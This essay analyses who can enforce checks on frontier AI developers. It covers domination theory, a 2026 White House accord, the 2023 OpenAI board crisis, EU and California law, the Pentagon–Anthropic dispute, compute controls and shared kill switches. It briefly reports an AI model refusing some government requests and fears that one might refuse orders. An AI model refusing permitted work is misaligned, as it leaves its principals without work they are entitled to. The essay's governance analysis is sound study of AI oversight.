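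The philosopher Niko Kolodny has made a similar objection. He thinks much of people's dislike of being in somebody's power is better explained as an objection to being another person's social inferior. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) answers him but accepts that both domination and subordination matter only because of what they do to individual people.

Ingham and Lovett reply to Simpson by asking when a group is really able to do something. Suppose two strangers in a restaurant could keep a woman out by standing together in the doorway, but neither could do it alone. Each would lose 1 by standing there and gain 5 if she stayed out. If each expects the other to stay seated, both will stay seated, and they would even if the gain were 500. A slave's master, however, can act alone as soon as he cares enough.

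On this view, a group can interfere with someone only if its members would act together if they all wanted to and cared enough. Ingham and Lovett call such a group a team, and any other group a "mere multitude". Most collections of people are multitudes, so a person can walk through a town without being in the power of every possible gang of passers-by.

Ingham and Lovett add that an ability is not enough for domination if only people with very unusual preferences would use it. A man could lock his housemate in her room, but he would go to prison for it. She can ignore the possibility that he wants to do it anyway, in the sense that nobody would behave differently if everyone knew for certain that he did not. They contrast this with a husband who has a legal right to stop his wife from working. She may be sure that he will never use it, but employers who don't know this may not offer her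 a job, so the right can affect her life even if he never uses it. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to settle the question. Ingham and Lovett's test makes the requirement more precise, though it can still be hard to say how people would behave if they knew more about one another.

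The two sides differ most clearly over Simpson's example of a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who breaks a caste rule in an Indian village. The other villagers could unite to stop him, but they all now reject the caste system. Simpson thinks that republicans must still call the man dominated, since only the villagers' consciences hold them back. Ingham and Lovett say that whether he is dominated depends on what the villagers believe about one another. If each believes that the others reject caste, a villager who privately changed his mind would expect no help and would do nothing, so the man is not dominated. If everyone believes that most people still support the rule, he is dominated even if the villagers around him happen to reject it.

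### How far the reply succeeds

Ingham and Lovett show that a coalition does not have power over somebody merely because its members could conceivably combine. But they also say that citizens can control officials only when elections and a suitable political culture have turned them into a team that is ready to act. A coalition that can restrain a ruler is therefore already organized, and the question is whether it could also act for some other purpose.

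Sometimes a coalition that can enforce a rule against a ruler probably could not use the same power to rob others. In Weingast's model, both groups can recognize an obvious breach, such as a tax without a vote of Parliament, as the signal to resist. They would have no comparable signal to start robbing the town's bakers. What the coalition can do depends on the rule that brings its members together, just as the inspector can act only when a refrigerator is too warm.

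This protection fails when the members already share a prejudice or an interest. Ingham and Lovett mention boycotts of shops that had voluntarily ended segregation, which organised customers could sustain. Second-order punishment can also keep a coalition's members in line, whether they are restraining a tyrant or persecuting a minority.

Requiring several parties to agree may still make abuse less common. Suppose each of five parties has an 80% chance of supporting a sanction against a real breach and a 20% chance of supporting an abusive one. If one party could act alone, it would punish 80% of breaches and commit 20% of possible abuses. If at least three of the five had to agree, and each decided independently, they would punish about 94% of breaches and commit about 6% of possible abuses. If at least four had to agree, they would commit fewer than 1% of possible abuses but punish only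 about 74% of breaches.

These figures depend heavily on the parties being independent and well-intentioned. If a shared prejudice gives each party a 60% chance of supporting an abuse, the rule of three lets it through about 68% of the time, which is worse than leaving the decision to one of them. Simpson could also say that making abuse unlikely does not make anybody free. This is a fair reply to republicans, who have insisted that probabilities are not what matters, but it is much less persuasive to someone who wants to suffer fewer abuses.

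Coalitions can also change. Suppose barons A and B seize 12 fields from C and take 6 each. C can offer to help B take all 12 if B keeps 7 and returns 5, leaving both better off. A, who now has nothing, can then offer C 6. Any division leaves some pair of barons who could do better together, so no pair is secure in power. If Kolodny is right that people mainly object to being somebody's inferior, this instability should matter a good deal, because a baron who loses today is not permanently beneath the other two. But where the same people always combine, as when one ethnic group has a lasting majority, those outside the coalition do have a master.

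Ingham and Lovett also concede to Hobbes that popular control "does not eliminate discretion so much as relocate it". Somebody has to decide whether gambling should be legal, and if legislators do not, the majority will. They mention that republicans might accept some domination as unavoidable and ask who should have discretion over what. Pettit offers another response. He imagines that Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice. If she asks for a drink and he refuses, he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. The comparison works less well for a state, where a majority may give instructions that constrain a minority.

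Spreading enforcement over many parties can make the power to enforce harder to use for anything except punishing an obvious breach, so it does more than move power from one ruler to another. But this effect depends on how the parties coordinate and what they already want, not just on how many there are.

### Telling an enforcer from a ruler

Nearly every enforcer can get something beyond obedience to the rule, so the difference from a ruler is one of degree. These questions help to judge it, whether the enforcer is an army, a company that rents out compute or a government department that buys AI systems:

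- Can the enforcer act whenever it likes, or only after a breach that others can see? If there is a breach, must it act, or can it offer to look away?
- Does a separate body decide whether there was a breach, and can anyone besides the enforcer bring a case?
- Can the enforcer only stop what the target is doing, or can it also take over the target's soldiers, computers or money?
- How much would the target lose by going elsewhere?
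- What does the enforcer lose by using the sanction, and can anyone replace it or cut off its resources?
- How many parties have to agree before the enforcer can act? Do they decide independently, and do the same ones always take the same side?

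## Who can enforce the checks on AI companies today

Most of the checks on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are the companies' own promises. A few are laws with fines attached. The US government also has power over these companies as a large customer, and in 2026 it used that power against one of them. We can test each check by supposing that someone resists it and asking who could then take away the staff, computing power or money they need.

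### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, for example to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

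An article in the National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising it. The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor and whether anyone outside the company will see the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common testing method. Desai observes that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and that a firm that helped design a company's controls might later assess them.

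A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticizes the accord more bluntly in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS also makes agreements with companies, but by law it must be able to monitor and enforce them. The accord mostly says what the companies "believe" they "should" do, and the official thinks any government lawyer would strike out both words. This is slightly unfair, since the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". But firmer verbs would have changed little. Companies take CFIUS agreements seriously because CFIUS can punish them for violations. In 2024, it announced that it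 had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking one of these agreements.

The 31 December deadline for hiring auditors comes from a meeting between the companies and the White House on 3 December. According to CNA, by that deadline each company is also to form its internal team and announce how it will put its controls in place. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before adopting the standards the auditors are supposed to apply.

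Suppose an auditor reports that a new model keeps breaking into systems it was told to leave alone, and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. The auditor can refuse to approve the controls but cannot stop the release. The report goes to the board committee, but the accord does not say what the committee must do with it. If the directors object and the chief executive ignores them, their last resort is to dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he returned within five days.

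### OpenAI's board and its staff

In November 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on it. The founders wanted directors who could put the mission ahead of profit. Formally, the board was one of the strongest private checks on any AI company.

- On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft heard the news just before the public did.
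- Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and this sale was now in doubt. Altman returned to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed, and late on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.
- A few hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.
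- On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. It said that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everybody. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman.
- Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

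Nobody disobeyed the board. Altman lost his job, and a court would probably have refused to reinstate him. But the directors also needed people to work for his successor, and no court would order 700 employees to do that. The employees could leave easily because Microsoft had offered to hire them, and many would have lost money by staying if the share sale had collapsed. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. The board could have held out, but it would have governed a nearly empty company while the same people continued their research at Microsoft.

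The letter also solved the coordination problem that usually protects those in charge, because each employee could see that hundreds of colleagues had promised to resign too. The directors gave the staff no comparable reason to unite behind them. Their statement that Altman was "not consistently candid" did not describe a breach that anyone else could see. Detailed public examples came only in 2024, when Helen Toner, one of the directors, said among other things that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. An explanation on the first day might have divided the staff, though their shares would still have given them a reason to want Altman back.

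Microsoft, the investors and the employees each had something OpenAI needed, but none of them alone could have forced the board to back down so quickly, so power did not quite pass from the board to a new ruler. They also did not get everything they wanted, since Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, when lawyers hired by the new directors concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

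The same employees could use their power to stop a chief executive from releasing a dangerous model. A board could probably enforce a decision to block a release more easily than one to dismiss a popular leader, because it would only need people to stop work. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its safety committee could halt a release. They could go to court if the company broke that commitment, so the committee has an ally that the 2023 board did not have.

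### Promises that a company can withdraw

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company can watch a model develop and hear the engineers' concerns, while one outside may get only a short time with the finished product.

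Evaluators embedded in an AI company depend on the company for their passes and passwords. If it cancels them, the evaluators can complain publicly, provided their contracts allow it, but they need somebody with more power to respond. Evaluators who want to keep their places also have some reason to avoid upsetting the company. Embedding them makes breaches easier to notice, which matters a good deal, but it gives nobody a new way to punish breaches. It would do more if the evaluators had to report their findings to a regulator with powers of its own.

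Anthropic has already withdrawn a major promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Semafor reported that under a new version, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while the others continue, the world may end up with equally powerful models from less careful companies. But the unconditional pledge would have mattered most when competitors were close behind and stopping was expensive, which is when the new policy lets the company continue. Hobbes's point that a ruler cannot bind himself applies to companies too. Anthropic could release itself from its pledge by publishing another document, and no outsider had the power to hold it to the old one.

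### Fines and orders

California has made such promises partly enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but empowers government bodies to verify their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law also requires the developers it covers to undergo outside audits.

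The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a developer broke the rules | The Commission | A state court, if the attorney general sues |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
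| Power over the model itself | The Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | None |
| Where the developer can appeal | The EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law | California's appeal courts |
| Who collects from a developer that will not pay | The courts and bailiffs of the member states | Officers carrying out the court's judgment |

The fines differ greatly in size. In March 2026 Anthropic was on track for annual revenue of almost $20 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic reopens talks with US Pentagon after feud over AI safety*. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while 3% of its annual turnover is about $600 million. The EU's €15 million figure exceeds 3% of turnover only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

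Suppose such a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a safety test it had promised and releasing a model a month early. A California fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. A European fine of $600 million would, if the company thought the chance of being fined was more than one in twelve. But the Commission would have to be willing to impose a fine near the maximum. A $60 million fine would deter the company only if it thought the fine very likely.

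SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its own published framework, so the attorney general can enforce commitments the developer wrote for itself. This matters more than the size of the fine. The developer can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish any significantly changed version, with its reasons, within thirty days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, but it would break the law if it ignored one that was still in its framework.

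The Commission has no police force, so it relies on national courts to collect fines from anyone who refuses to pay. This should work against the largest American developers, which have offices, customers and bank accounts in Europe. Appeals can take years, and the Commission sometimes loses them. Google lost its final appeal in 2024 against a €2.42 billion fine imposed in 2017 over its shopping service. But in 2022 the General Court cancelled most of a decision against Intel, including a €1.06 billion fine from 2009, because it found that the Commission had not proved its case.

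Outside pressure could still discourage the European Commission from punishing an American AI company. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened to open a trade investigation in response. Governments of European countries that export heavily to the United States may decide that punishing an American AI company is not worth a tariff. Antigua faced a similar problem after it won its World Trade Organization case against the United States over online gambling.

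Neither the Commission nor California seems to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under these laws. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the Commission has had its powers for about four months, so it is too early to conclude that they will not use their powers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government, which wanted fewer safety restrictions, took the most forceful action against an AI company in 2026. Anthropic had supplied its model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

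These terms were a weak check on the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes them as a purely contractual limit. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not see what the military asked the model to do, alter the model, or shut it down. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would have had to find out from somebody else, and could then have sued or refused to supply the next model.

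In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei he had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give them up. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it.

Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private companies to supply what it needs for national security. The two threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces and the other as essential to them. In *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, Copp and Duncan quoted Jerry McGinn, a defence industry expert, who doubted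 that anybody had ever used the Act in this way. Hegseth did not carry out the second threat.

The Pentagon made a last offer two days before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told CBS News that the offer's wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will" (*Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer*), and Amodei refused it. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He warned of civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Several agencies began cutting off access the same day. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different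 laws.

### Who was trying to command whom

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon argued that an elected president and the officials he appoints should decide how to use the armed forces, within the law, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own restrictions. Officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that they did not intend to break the law. They also worried that Claude might refuse an order at a critical moment. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its requests, although Anthropic had worked with the government to fix this.

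One of Hegseth's under-secretaries, Emil Michael, added that Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. If they did propose this, it is easy to see why the Pentagon disliked it, since an officer might have had to wait for a private company's permission during an attack.

Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill without human supervision. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law offered less protection than it seemed. He said military decisions belonged to the government, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

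That offer matters because a supplier has little command over a customer that can easily go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and within days OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The Pentagon's complaint would have been much stronger against a supplier with no rivals, because that supplier could have done far more to dictate how the military operated.

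The Pentagon had more leverage over Anthropic. If it had only stopped buying Claude, the company would have lost a contract worth up to $200 million. But it also ordered its contractors to stay away from Anthropic, which put at risk business with companies across the economy. Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Because the sanction depended directly on Anthropic's answer, the Pentagon could use it to command the company as well as punish it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

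It would be strange for the Pentagon to choose a partner it believed might sabotage its systems, and the email suggests that it used the designation to win a negotiation. A more charitable reading is that the Pentagon feared the restrictions themselves, and would have had no reason to once Anthropic dropped them. The courts disagreed about which reading was closer to the truth.

### Two courts and two laws

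Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the broader measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the first law concerned sabotage by an adversary and did not allow Hegseth to order contractors to boycott a company. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use.

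Lin's ruling sets a limit close to the line between a customer's ordinary power and a power to command. The Pentagon may still choose its suppliers and end its contracts with Anthropic for any lawful reason, but it may not threaten Anthropic's business with everyone else because of what the company says in public.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that the losses were irreparable because nobody could make the government pay for them, even if Anthropic won. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

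The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law in this second case, covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority applied this word to how Anthropic trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, even though the company's motives were good. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the opinion that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He also rejected the free-speech claim because he thought Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

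The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), since the law in her case required a bad motive and the law in theirs did not. But the courts' accounts of the government's reasons are hard to reconcile, because Lin saw retaliation for speech and Katsas saw a failed negotiation.

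Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the majority had left future contractors to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a threat to national security. Lawyers have described other companies that might also be designated. The National Law Review article mentions a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the case of a logistics company that will not send its employees into a war zone without adequate protection. A defence secretary may never designate such companies, but a contractor who knows that he could will probably hesitate to refuse him.

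On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). It argued that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no question of broad legal importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The September decision therefore remains the latest ruling. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the decision does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

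Judges restrained the executive here, though they command no soldiers. The agencies complied with Lin's first order for more than five months, even though the president had publicly told them to do the opposite. But the government kept the part of the ban that mattered most to the Pentagon, because it had relied on two laws and "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts it. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If Anthropic wins a rehearing, it may have little of that business left to recover.

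Anthropic and the other companies signed the White House accord four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, knowing what this administration could do to a company that refused its demands. That may encourage them to meet their deadlines even though the accord has no penalties. But the administration could just as easily use its influence to get a model released over an auditor's objections, and a company that fears the government would have a reason to comply even if that meant departing from the accord.

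### Whether voluntary checks are empty

One objection to voluntary checks is that companies will keep their promises only while it suits them. The usual reply is that breaking a promise can hurt a company even without a regulator. Journalists may expose the company, customers and staff may leave, insurers may refuse to cover it, and the people it harms may sue.

A 2024 case at OpenAI is good evidence that publicity can work. In May of that year the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, and had threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised within days, and the company released former employees from the agreements without any regulator ordering it to. OpenAI depended on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and the people affected could all see that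 the company had treated them badly.

The evidence about customers is mixed. After the Pentagon turned on Anthropic, the company's app reached the top of Apple's download charts, and groups representing Google, Apple and other technology companies urged Trump to reconsider. So some people will reward a company for keeping a promise that costs it money. But in its first months the dispute drove away business customers who feared losing government work. The D.C. Circuit noted in September that Anthropic's reported value had risen from $380 billion in early March to more than $900 billion. That rise may be weak evidence of the designation's effects, because Lin's order had protected Anthropic from most of them and demand for AI was growing quickly anyway.

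Lawsuits can cost AI companies large sums. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books it had collected to train its models. Lawsuits may also change how companies behave. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. News coverage may have influenced that decision as much as the legal risk did. A company's published promises can help people who sue it later, because they can point to precautions it promised but did not take.

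Insurers could do some of a regulator's work by charging careless companies more, but so far they seem more inclined to avoid covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. A company that cannot buy insurance has to bear its own losses, which gives it some reason to be careful, but it also has no insurer to inspect its precautions.

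All of these punishments work best when somebody notices the harm and can trace it to a company. Customers cannot boycott a developer for skipping a test they never heard about. Auditors and embedded evaluators could help most with this problem, provided they can publish what they find. The accord does not require publication, which weakens the best argument for relying on it.

None of these punishments is adequate for a very large disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could remove this risk by spending $300 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the precaution is well worth the money to society. But a lawsuit could take at most the company's whole value, so the company's expected loss is only $100 million, and it would save money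 by doing nothing. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. His point applies equally to fines, lost customers and falling share prices. If the possible damage is much greater than the company's value, somebody has to be able to stop the release.

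## Computing power as a means of enforcement

When fines are not enough and somebody has to stop the model itself, taking away its compute is often the most practical way. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds and a developer can replace lost staff.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why regulators find compute easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs are detectable because they use so much electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a buyer, and inspectors can measure a run by counting its arithmetic operations. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. As of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan dominated production of the most advanced chips, and its only competitors were Samsung and Intel. All three depend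 on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Some controls act before a breach and others after it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare this to a tax system, in which employers withhold tax from wages and the tax office later pursues anyone who underpaid. The table lists the main controls on compute, starting with the sale of the chip. The last column follows Ansari's ratings.

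| Control | Who can use it | How soon it works | What it can do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Exporting governments and chipmakers | Months or years, because chips already sold keep working | Limit growth, or set conditions for future sales | In use |
| Suspending a cloud account | The cloud provider, or a government with power over it | Minutes, once somebody decides | Stop the customer's work, and possibly copy it | In use |
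| Licences built into chips | Whoever signs the licences | When the current licence runs out | Stop the chip or slow it down | Needs research |
| Licences that several parties must sign | Enough of those parties together | The same, plus the time they take to agree | Stop the chip or slow it down | Speculative |

### Chip sales

The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, so on 16 November 2026 the department released a rule on remote access. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters will need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve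 such companies have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports.

Even 750 H100s could perform 4 × 10²⁴ operations in about two months, if each sustained an optimistic 10¹⁵ operations a second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly this figure for training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025. The rule may keep Chinese companies out of the largest foreign data centres, but they could still train a capable model in one just below the limit.

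Smuggling is another problem. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. The agency that enforces the controls had very limited resources to stop this.

One proposed remedy is to check where chips are by timing their replies. A server at a known location sends a chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that proves its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer means the chip is nearby. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, while a chip in the same city as the server could answer in one or two. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a total cost of less than $1 million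 over several years.

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia could turn down their next order, but it would lose the sale.

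Nvidia's interests therefore conflict with the job it has taken on. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that Huang has long lobbied against strict controls, arguing that they hand the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei. President Trump has backed that argument, while many in Congress want tougher rules. Sales controls work only while both the government and the chipmaker are willing to turn down business.

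Because buyers will also want next year's chips, a seller can attach conditions to those, even though refusing a sale gives it no control over what anybody runs on the chips they already have. The November rule also lets Washington respond with import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion. Around the time the rule was released, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. American pressure may not have been the reason, but a government that depends on imported chips has to consider what the exporter wants.

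### Data centres and cloud access

A cloud provider can act much faster, since it can suspend a customer's account in minutes, and providers already do this routinely. However, a customer can move to another provider, and a developer that owns its data centres has no provider to suspend it. A government would then need an order against the developer and, if the developer resisted, police who could enter the building or an electricity company willing to cut the power.

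The provider also has to notice that something is wrong. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide what they are doing. A customer can also divide the work among several providers. In one analysis, a training run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Unless the providers compared records, each might see nothing unusual.

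Training a model this way is harder because the chips have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections. Startups have done it with models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small compared with frontier models. If the methods keep improving, a regulator could eventually face a training run that no single provider can stop.

Besides stopping a customer's work, whoever controls a data centre may be able to copy the customer's model from its machines and run it for their own purposes. Some chips can encrypt a customer's data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, but Ansari notes that this protection does not yet cover jobs spread across many chips, which include all frontier training. A state that seized a data centre to stop a dangerous system could therefore end up in possession of that system.

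### Controls inside the chip

A third approach is to build the control into the chip, so that it works wherever the chip goes. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which each chip contains thousands of tiny security circuits, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each circuit holds an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Only a digitally signed licence can top it up, and when it reaches zero the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. In a similar proposal, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1% of its normal speed.

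The length of the licence determines how quickly this control works. If each licence lasts a month, a dangerous system might run for another month after everyone has agreed to stop it, but with hourly licences a broken internet connection could shut down a hospital's AI system within an hour.

The chip itself can only stop or slow down, but whoever signs the licences could use the threat of either to command the owner, as the restaurant inspector could. Ansari thinks many states would reject remote disablement because it would give one government this power over everyone who had bought its chips.

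None of these chips exists yet. Ansari's taxonomy covers twenty hardware mechanisms, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Those that governments can already use are mostly familiar, such as cloud billing records, electricity meters, physical inspections and export controls. Those a treaty would need most are much less developed. Meters that count a chip's operations, mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model and off-switches inside chips all still need research.

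Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take eighteen months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread enough to matter. If serious work began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. By then chipmaking may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the controls. Ansari thinks this spread could happen as early as 2032 or as late as 2036. His ratings are based on his own reading of published work, and he acknowledges that secret projects may be further ahead.

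### Five keys to one switch

If it is too dangerous for one party to hold an off-switch, several could hold a shared key, a control that works only when a set number of independent holders approve. Suppose five bodies in different countries each hold a key to a large AI system, and any three can together shut it down. Suppose also that each body has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning that somebody has bribed, threatened or taken it over and can use its key to help shut down a system that should keep running.

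A captor needs at least three keys. There are ten possible sets of exactly three captured holders and five sets of exactly four, so if the captures are independent, the chance that somebody can misuse the switch is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.009.

That is less than a tenth of the risk with a single holder. Sharing the switch also makes a needed stop more likely. If all five holders are honest and each has a 90% chance of signing when the system is dangerous, at least three will sign about 99% of the time. If we include the 10% chance of capture, and captured holders refuse to sign, the figure falls to about 95%, still higher than with a single holder.

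Now add a 5% chance of one event that captures all five holders at once. They might all use the same security software, for instance, and somebody might find a flaw in it. The risk of misuse becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.009 ≈ 0.058.

The table compares some other arrangements. The last column assumes that all the holders are honest.

| Signatures needed | Misuse if captures are independent | Misuse with a 5% chance that one event captures everybody | Chance that a needed stop succeeds |
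|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% | 99.9% |

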